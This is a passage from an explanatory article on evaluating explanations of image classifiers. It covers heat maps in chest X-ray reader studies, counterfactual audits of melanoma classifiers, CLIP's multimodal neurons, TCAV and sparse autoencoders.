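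The largest gap was for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists'. Grad-CAM did better on large findings and worse on long or irregular ones. When a patient had several separate patches of disease, it often marked one big area covering them all. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to low resolution. Their Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 positions, while the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each position covered a square about 140 pixels across.

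*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found a similar gap for newly trained networks tested on Stanford X-rays. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, while radiologists scored 88.8%.

### What a poor match can mean

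Overlap can be low because the classifier relied on a shortcut, in which case a faithful map should miss the disease. It can also be low because the map marked the wrong place even though the classifier used the disease. Saporta and colleagues point out that their scores can't be used to tell which fault is present, or whether both are.

It is also possible that neither is at fault. If a classifier needs only the edge of a large lesion to recognise it, a faithful map will mark only the edge. In the example with 100 squares, a map that marked ten squares inside the outline would have an overlap of 0.10, even if those ten were all the evidence the classifier used. This may be true of support devices, which the network recognised with an AUC of 0.969, although the average overlap was 0.163. A coarse map fits a thin tube badly, and part of the tube may be enough to identify it.

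A good match is also weak evidence. The heart is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a program that always marked that area would score well on enlarged hearts without using the network. Localisation measures whether a map marks the disease where a radiologist would, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

A map could still be useful if it looked less plausible whenever the classifier was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a score they call anatomical enrichment, the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If 80% of the attribution falls on a chest that fills half the image, the enrichment is 1.6. They trained their networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

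The table gives AUCs for how well two scores separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false alarms. One score was the enrichment of the Grad-CAM map. The other was the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold for reporting a finding.

| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
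| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was a modest guide everywhere, and enrichment was useful only in Hanoi. Adding enrichment to a detector that combined confidence with a check on the network's stability never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the maps were uninformative because a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so the map marks the chest whether the network is right or wrong. The maps had passed the randomisation test, so a heat map can depend on what a network has learned without helping to detect its mistakes. However, enrichment is a crude summary, and a radiologist might notice details that it ignores.

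### A model with a deliberate bias

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed clinicians heat maps. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes.

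The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The next six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers had randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. A ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague instead of a model.

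One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps marked features outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
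|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (the table's figures are rounded). The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study found no clear benefit but does not rule out a moderate one. Even the top of that range would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

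Unfaithful maps do not seem to explain the result, because a map that marks bone is a reasonable account of a network that estimates age. Jabbour also told MDedge that the team had meant the fault to be obvious. Many clinicians may not have known what to look for. Two-thirds of the participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Unwarned participants in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment also did not reject a classifier that relied on an irrelevant signal. The Michigan study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their professions. Radiologists might have read the maps more critically.

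### Boxes or typical examples

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions compared two types of explanation in an experiment with 132 US radiologists and 88 US physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant examined eight chest X-rays and then saw a suggested diagnosis for each, supposedly from an AI tool called ChestAId. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong.

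Half of the experiment used local explanations, which were boxes around the abnormal area. The other half used global explanations, each of which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and told the physician that the tool had found the two images similar. These were the shares of correct diagnoses:

| Advice | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
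| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Boxes clearly helped more than examples when the advice was correct. For instance, 64% of physicians correctly diagnosed a rib fracture on one X-ray with a box, compared with 46% with an example. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either type of explanation. The small difference could easily be chance, because there were far fewer cases with wrong advice.

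The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the advice, which they call simple trust or "reliance without verification". Boxes increased this trust whether the advice was right or wrong. A box shows physicians where to look, which saves time, but it seems to do little to make them check the diagnosis. The physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful than advice with examples.

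The experiment tested ideal explanations, since three radiologists had prepared the boxes and examples by hand. A real heat map would often be less precise. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

### How far wrong advice pulls doctors

Accepting an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence is usually called automation bias. It can be strong even when the system gives no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

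When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience offered only partial protection. Doctors may trust real products less, especially if they often see them fail.

The effect can be much smaller. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that dermatologists lost about seven percentage points when the advice was wrong and gained three when it was right. They had recorded their own answers before seeing the advice, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

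### Reader studies since 2025

Research on this subject has grown quickly, but the newer work does not overturn the finding that heat maps give little protection against wrong advice. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Almost half of the studies were published in 2025. The median number of clinicians was ten, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

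Of 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But some compared doctors who had both AI and explanations with doctors who had neither, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's advice. One of the better studies separated the two by having 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was about seven readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed because of the heat maps, 31% became wrong.

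In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected doctors against the model's errors. Two found protection, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment outside their main analysis, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. People had designed these explanations by hand, as in the Johns Hopkins experiment.

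Ud Din and colleagues consider example-based explanations, such as similar cases or counterfactual images, more promising, but their evidence is limited. In the largest study, 118 people preferred counterfactual images to maps from LIME and LRP and trusted them more, but they were not experts. The Johns Hopkins physicians did worse with typical examples than with boxes when the advice was right. However, in one experiment with 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases, so the idea deserves a larger test.

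Some of the most impressive gains may come simply from doctors looking at the same images twice. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy with Grad-CAM, but they always read the scans without it first. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive-care doctors checked each X-ray for air around the lungs, then immediately reviewed it with the AI's heat map. In both designs, an improvement could come from the second look, the AI's advice or the map.

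*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) showed physicians one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. The physicians trusted about half of the incorrect diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. A box with a written report did best, but 32% of the diagnoses made with it were still false and 20% were partly false. Because there were so few cases for each type, the ranking is less reliable than the general finding that physicians often trust incorrect AI diagnoses.

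The best evidence that heat maps help doctors comes from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, as reported in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025). Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with AI and heat maps than with AI alone. They followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation can help in this way even if it does not reproduce the network's reasoning, just as simplified scientific models help people understand things despite describing them inaccurately. Heat maps can therefore improve a doctor's judgement in some settings, but nobody has yet established which ones, and the Michigan result makes it unwise to assume that they help when the model is biased.

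Pathology offers much less evidence. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a July 2026 study of prostate biopsies, compared a program that marks suspicious tissue with 11 pathologists who worked without it. The study did not include pathologists using the program, so it could not measure whether the marked areas improved their diagnoses or led them to accept the program's mistakes.

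### The same maps in a developer's hands

A developer or auditor can use explanations differently from a doctor. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) observes that engineers want explanations to find faults, while clinicians care about whether an output is medically relevant. It gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records. Inspection showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death, which holds only as long as priests visit the same kinds of patients. A doctor who saw one prediction at a time might never have noticed the pattern.

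Auditors can look for such patterns across many cases. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends comparing the main contributors to correct predictions with those to incorrect ones, but warns that the two may overlap. Auditors can also test a suspicion by altering the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped laterality markers. A doctor diagnosing a waiting patient has one map and usually no way to alter the image and rerun the network.

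This is a good reason to keep heat maps as a research tool, but it does not make them a reliable alarm. Chapagai and colleagues found that enrichment shifted between hospitals, and an automatic monitor could detect such a shift. But its direction depended on the disease and the type of network, so one could not tell from a shift whether the decisions had become worse.

Chapagai and colleagues found a more serious fault without heat maps. At the original hospital, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it detected 0.8%, even though it ranked patients with oedema well above most others, because the threshold for reporting the condition did not suit Stanford. A heat map beside each positive result could not have exposed this, since almost none of the Stanford patients with oedema had a positive result. The researchers recommend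 using labelled X-rays from each new hospital to reset the thresholds before doctors rely on the classifier.

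## Five skin-cancer classifiers examined with altered images

Auditors can test a cue by altering it in an image, but they first have to identify it. Heat maps had revealed the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, but they are less useful for photographs of skin. A dermatologist who checks a mole for melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, considers how dark it is, how many colours it has, and whether its pigment forms an irregular network. These properties share the same pixels, so a heat map that marks the mole can't show which of them influenced the classifier. Lighting and colour balance affect every pixel, so a heat map can't locate them.

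Alex DeGrave, who had also led the COVID-19 study, faced this problem with Cai and other colleagues when examining five melanoma classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). Maps from expected gradients, SHAP and Grad-CAM showed only that a classifier might be using the lesion, the abnormal patch of skin, and some maps did not show even that. The team therefore trained image generators to produce counterfactual images and asked dermatologists to describe what had changed.

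### The classifiers

Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps for the general public. The researchers extracted the networks from the apps' Android installation files. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known research classifier whose developers had reported "dermatologist-level" performance. ModelDerm is a research model from 2018, and a later version has a CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition, which ran 90 networks on eight flipped or rotated copies of each image, so the researchers trained a smaller version with three networks. Developers of other prominent systems declined to share them.

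The audit used 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. All showed melanomas or harmless lesions that resemble melanomas. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on a further 282 photographs that were not in their training data, so the audit explains the decisions of classifiers that were often wrong.

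### Training a generator against a classifier

The researchers adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. They trained one generator for each classifier and image collection, ten in all, while the classifiers stayed fixed. The generator G takes an image x and a target c, which is one of ten ranges of the classifier's output (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on). It produces an altered image, x′ = G(x, c). DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, his doctoral thesis, gives a loss with three terms:

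loss = L_real + 3 · L_same + L_output.

The term L_real encourages the generator to produce realistic images. A second network, the discriminator D, is trained alongside the generator to give real images high scores and generated images low ones. L_real is −D(x′), so the generator lowers its loss by producing images that D scores highly.

L_same rewards similarity to the original:

L_same = |x − G(x, b)| + |x − G(x′, b)|,

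where b is the range that contains the classifier's output for the original image, and the bars stand for the total difference between pixels. Under the first part, asking for the output that the image already gets should leave the image unchanged. The second part requires cycle consistency (recovering the original from the altered image), as in the COVID-19 study.

L_output rewards the wanted output. If t is the middle of the target range and p is the classifier's output for the altered image, then

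L_output = t · ln(t/p) + (1 − t) · ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

For a target of 0.95, this term is 0 when the classifier outputs 0.95, about 0.49 when it outputs 0.5, and 2.65 when it outputs 0.05.

After training, the program generates two versions of each lesion image, a "benign" one for the lowest range of classifier outputs and a "malignant" one for the highest. In one pair, Scanoma's outputs were 0.08 and 0.94, on either side of its 0.50 threshold. The two versions differed in the lesion's pigmentation and in dots on the surrounding skin. Both images in a pair are generated, so a change that the generator makes to every image appears in both and is not mistaken for a reason behind the decision.

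The researchers chose the similarity weight of 3 by eye, lowering it from the original method's 100 until they could see differences between the two versions. The size of the differences therefore depends partly on this setting.

They also corrected a fault in the original method. Its discriminator compared generated images with real images that got the target output, which rewarded the generator for copying everything typical of those images, whether or not the classifier used it. To demonstrate this, they trained a classifier on images without artificial marks, then put a red dot on every melanoma in the generator's training data. The original generator altered the dot, which wrongly suggested that the classifier relied on it. The corrected method compared generated images with all real images, and its generator did not alter the dot. The image translation in the COVID-19 study had the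 same fault as the original method.

### What the dermatologists saw

The researchers kept a lesion only if, for all five classifiers, its altered versions fell on the correct sides of the threshold and had no obvious artefacts. They used 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The findings therefore describe lesions that the generators could alter convincingly.

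Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou, the dermatologists on the team, judged the pairs independently. The pairs appeared in random order, and neither reader knew which version was "malignant" or which classifier it came from. They first chose the version more likely to be a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had judged 100 pairs, the team turned the descriptions into a list of standard terms, to which the readers could still add. The researchers counted a property as pointing towards melanoma if the readers saw more of it in the malignant version more than twice as often as in the benign one.

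| Property | Direction |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually melanoma |
| Irregular pigment network | Melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, on dermoscopic images |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Melanoma or benign, depending on the classifier |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes melanoma on clinical ones |
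| Pinker image | Benign for DeepDerm, melanoma for Scanoma |
| Darker surrounding skin | Melanoma, on clinical images |

The readers noted a darker lesion in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier. Dermatologists also associate dark pigment, several colours and irregular pigment networks with melanoma, so the classifiers partly relied on the same signs as doctors.

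Brown spots on the surrounding skin are harder to interpret. They can indicate sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma, and DeGrave cites a later study in which melanomas had sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles did. A classifier that uses the spots may be using real evidence that diagnostic guidelines leave out. But the spots made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely, so at least some were probably wrong. Hair looks more like a shortcut. According to HealthITAnalytics, Daneshjou suggested that a classifier could link hair to melanoma if its training images happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin.

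Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, so using signs that doctors recognise evidently does not guarantee good diagnoses.

### A melanoma that ModelDerm missed

ModelDerm classified one dermoscopic image of a melanoma as benign. In the altered version that it classified as malignant, the lesion was lighter and redder and had more colours, and the surrounding skin had less hair.

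More colours would also make a dermatologist more suspicious, but a lighter lesion would not. The redness did not match the pink rim that doctors sometimes see around melanomas, and hair is probably irrelevant. The explanation suggests that ModelDerm gave these features the wrong weight, perhaps because it was trained only on clinical photographs. But all four changes appeared together, so the pair of images does not show which one altered the decision or whether one alone would have been enough.

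Scanoma made a more understandable mistake when it classified a benign lesion as melanoma. The counterfactual images suggested that dark pigment and an irregular network led to this classification, and the team's dermatologists said they would have taken a biopsy for the same reasons.

### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

The best check is to change only one property of an image and run the classifier again. No technique could reliably add an irregular pigment network to a lesion without altering something else, but a program can change only the colour. DeGrave and colleagues converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to a format that separates lightness from colour, shifted the colour by a fixed amount in various directions, and converted the images back.

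The outputs changed as expected from the dermatologists' readings. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's average output and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change for any classifier and colour was a fall of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other ways of shifting the colour, described in DeGrave's thesis, led to similar conclusions. The colour shifts resemble those made by automatic white balance in digital cameras, so the same mole could get a different score if photographed with a different camera or under a different lamp.

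This is strong evidence about colour because it does not depend on the generator. The researchers did not test hair, brown spots or pigment networks in this way, so those findings are less certain.

### Properties that change together

The generator could easily leave the red dot unchanged because it had nothing to do with the lesion's appearance. Other properties are harder to separate. If very dark lesions in real photographs nearly always have several colours, the discriminator may reject a dark lesion with only one. The generator would then change both the darkness and the number of colours, even if the classifier used only the darkness.

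The surrounding skin was often darker in malignant versions, especially for SIIM-ISIC, which could represent a person with darker skin, a dimmer photograph or a shadow. The 2023 preprint argued that this finding helped to explain why dermatology classifiers perform worse on dark skin. The thesis is more cautious, because the researchers had since changed the brightness of images in three ways and reached conclusions that varied with the method. The audit did not establish whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or lighting. Either could disadvantage people with dark skin, since camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin.

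The generators may also have missed some properties. Similar generators are poor at making large changes of shape, so these might rarely alter a lesion's size even if a classifier used it. The readers could report only what they noticed and had words for. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, although eye specialists find this difficult and nobody has fully described the cues. Cai and Daneshjou usually agreed on a property's direction but not on how often it appeared, so the counts are a poor measure of a property's importance.

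### Realistic changes and invisible ones

Alterations that nobody can see can also change a classifier's output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that they run from 0 to 1, that the gradient of the melanoma logit has an average size of 0.01 for each number, and that the gradient stays constant as the image changes. The logit would then rise by about 5.9 if every number changed by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the logit. That rise is enough to take a predicted probability from 5% to 95%.

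An image altered like this is an adversarial example. The classifier's output does change, but a dermatologist can see no difference to describe. A method that rewards small changes can easily produce such an image. In the dermatology audit, the images in a pair differed visibly, but an invisible pattern could still have caused most of the change in output. The colour test rules out this explanation for the effect of colour, but not for the effects of the other properties.

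Many newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing it in small steps. To alter a photograph, a program adds noise, then removes it while steering the result towards a different label. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the resulting changes were adversarial. For each classifier, they trained a copy from different random weights to imitate its outputs. If an altered image changes the original classifier's label but not the copy's, the alteration probably exploited a quirk of the original's weights.

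The next table shows their results for two classifiers that had learned shortcuts. One detected smiles in photographs where smiling faces tended to appear with a copyright tag. The other detected cancer in tissue images where all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. SCE is the researchers' own method. The last column is the product of the two before it.

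| Classifier | Method | Changed the original's label | Of these, also changed the copy's | Changed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| Smiles | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| Smiles | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| Smiles | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94% |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16% |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41% |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 47% |
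| Tissue | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 53% |

DiME scores very well when only changed labels are counted, but most of its changes did not affect the copy of the classifier. SCE did much better, partly because it searches for changes using a smoothed imitation of the classifier. This may give it an advantage in the test, because the copy is also an imitation. SCE also forces a second counterfactual image to differ from the first. For a classifier of blond hair, one change darkened the hair and another altered whether the face looked male or female, revealing a shortcut that might not have been found with a single image.

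*Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes a simpler test: blur the altered image slightly and run the classifier again. Blurring destroys very fine patterns, so if the label reverts to the original, this suggests that the change was adversarial. But a classifier may legitimately depend on fine detail, such as a pigment network, and the test could wrongly reject an explanation based on that detail.

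Researchers usually measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is low when they are similar. An altered image shares most of its pixels with the original, so the FID can be low even when the alteration looks false. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) therefore also uses a split version, which compares altered images with originals from the other half of the collection. Even then, a method can score better on realism by altering images less, but it then changes fewer labels. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which concerns detectors of faked images, therefore varies the strength of the alterations and compares methods along the whole resulting curve.

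### Controls with a known answer

None of these measures shows whether an audit identifies the property that a classifier uses. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this with classifiers they had trained to recognise one known property. Their diffusion model has seven settings, one for each item on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. Raising one setting from 0 to 1 is supposed to add the corresponding property to a lesion and leave the others unchanged.

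Changing one setting also changed other features of the images. A separate network, trained on experts' labels, measured these changes. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the network's pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations, but it increased the score for a bluish-white veil by 7.2. In one test, the average colour of about 80% of the images also fell outside the normal range for real photographs, until the researchers corrected the noise from which the model started.

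The audit also failed its first test, because it did not identify the veil as the target of a classifier trained to recognise veils. Rahman and colleagues traced this to the training images, in which veils were so rare that the images labelled "veil" and "no veil" differed more in their blood vessels than in their veils. They then trained 16 new classifiers on pairs of images that differed in one property and closely matched in the other six. The audit identified the right property for all 16, whereas TCAV, the method that tests user-defined concepts, did so for 11. When the labels came from a different network, the audit was right for all 12 classifiers of three properties, but there were too few images to test the fourth. The researchers devised these tests after the first failure but set the rules for passing before running them.

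In the audit, raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection. The average increase was 3.12, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. The logit also rose in all six classifiers trained on another collection. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels sometimes responded too, but after the researchers adjusted for differences in output scale, the response of the main group of melanoma classifiers was about four times as large.

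This supports DeGrave and colleagues' finding that melanoma classifiers rely on pigmentation. Altering only the colour of the images also changed the logits, as it had in the earlier audit. Rahman and colleagues divided the effect of the pigmentation setting among the changes they had measured. Pigmentation and overall colour contributed similar amounts, and most of the variation in the logits remained unexplained. No dermatologist examined the generated images, so it is unclear whether the added pigmentation resembled the irregular patterns that doctors associate with melanoma.

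## What the hidden units of CLIP and other vision models represent

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. CLIP, their network for matching images with text, labelled the photograph "iPod". It similarly labelled a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Unlike in the skin-cancer audits, it was obvious which visible change had altered the output, but it was unclear why a written word could outweigh the object it was attached to. To find out, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP's individual units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

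CLIP can classify a photograph using any labels a user writes. One half turns the photograph into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for each label, and the program chooses the label whose list is most similar to the photograph's. Users soon found that better-worded labels made mistakes such as classifying an apple as an iPod much rarer, so CLIP's list for the photograph probably still contained information about the apple.

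To measure how often such tricks work, the researchers trained a simple classifier on CLIP's units and wrote text in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs. The text changed 7% to 8% of the pixels.

| Text added | Wrong label the text was meant to produce | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

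"Meow" and dollar signs are associated with cats and piggy banks but do not name them, so the classifier was responding to associations as well as matching written words to labels.

### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

One unit near the end of CLIP's image network responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares it to a human brain cell that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Older image networks do not seem to have such units. A person-detecting unit in Inception, for example, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

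Another CLIP unit responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, which may explain why adding dollar signs to an image can make CLIP label it a piggy bank. If the text activates the same unit as the object, later steps cannot use that unit to tell the two apart. But text changes many units at once, so the wrong label alone does not prove that this unit caused the error.

### How researchers read a unit

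The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Another method, feature visualisation, adjusts the pixels of an image to make the unit's activation as high as possible. Simonyan and colleagues did this with a logit to produce their composite picture of a dog. Goh and colleagues also made images of English words and recorded which words activated each unit.

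Feature visualisation works less well when a unit responds to several different things, because the resulting image may blend them into nonsense or show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore added a term to the procedure that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or buildings. In a sample of 50 units, they judged that 38 had one interpretable meaning, nine responded to several unrelated things, and three were unclear.

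The images that activate a unit most can give a false impression of what it usually responds to. One unit responds more strongly to the word "Ghana" than to any other country name. Researchers labelled more than 400 images that activated it to different degrees, without knowing how strongly each image did so. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations were far more common and seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would have called it a unit for flags and names, and missed a possible source of bias.

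Some information doesn't appear to have its own unit. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information lay in a direction, meaning a particular combination of many units' activations.

### Testing a concept as a direction

Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in 2018. The method looks for a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept the user has chosen. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The developer runs pictures of striped things and random things through the network and records the activations of one layer. The developer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v has length 1 and points in the direction in which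 the linear classifier's score for "striped" rises fastest.

For a zebra photograph with activations a, TCAV calculates how fast the zebra logit h changes as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative:

S = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

If the gradient ∇h(a) is (0.5, −0.2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then S = 0.3 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.1. A step of 0.1 in the "striped" direction would raise the logit by about 0.11. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Developers compare this score with scores for vectors trained on random pictures, because any direction will raise the logit for some photographs.

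The score uses only the sign of each effect, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. The vector may also capture something that often appears with stripes in the example pictures, such as grass.

### More features than units

Researchers want to find a network's internal features without having to guess them first, as they must with TCAV. Examining single units works poorly if many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as one explanation for such units. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, as long as the directions do not overlap too much.

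A layer with only two units can hold three features this way. For example, "wheel" could have the direction (1, 0), "whiskers" (−0.5, 0.87) and "petals" (−0.5, −0.87). An image with only whiskers then produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). The network can measure a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the products. This gives about 1 for whiskers and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative values into 0. The network can therefore recover the right feature, even though all three features change the first unit's activation.

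If the image has both whiskers and petals, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and each feature measures 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. Photographs plausibly meet this condition, since most contain no wheels, whiskers or petals.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list z, with one number for each internal feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

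z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c),  x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ z_j.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, with strength λ. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z, for instance K = 32.

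The autoencoder learns its own features, whereas a concept bottleneck model computes its label from concepts that people chose in advance. An autoencoder can therefore find features that nobody thought of, but nothing in its training requires a feature to match a concept that people would recognise.

### Dividing one decision and switching a feature off

A simplified version of the apple photograph shows how features can account for a decision. Suppose that a layer has two activations, and that a classifier subtracts 1.5 times the first from 2 times the second to get its preference for "iPod" over "apple", which is the difference between their logits. For activations of (2.8, 3.8), the preference is 7.6 − 4.2 = 3.4. If these are the only two labels, the probability of "iPod" is about 97%. An autoencoder with b = 0 finds three active features:

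| Feature | Direction | Activation | Effect per unit of activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | (1, 0) | 2 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Written "iPod" | (0, 1) | 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Paper | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The contributions add up to 3.7, but the true preference is 3.4. The decoder rebuilt the activations as (2.6, 3.8), leaving an error of (0.2, 0), which contributes the missing −0.3. A complete account of the decision has to include this −0.3 as a contribution that no feature explains.

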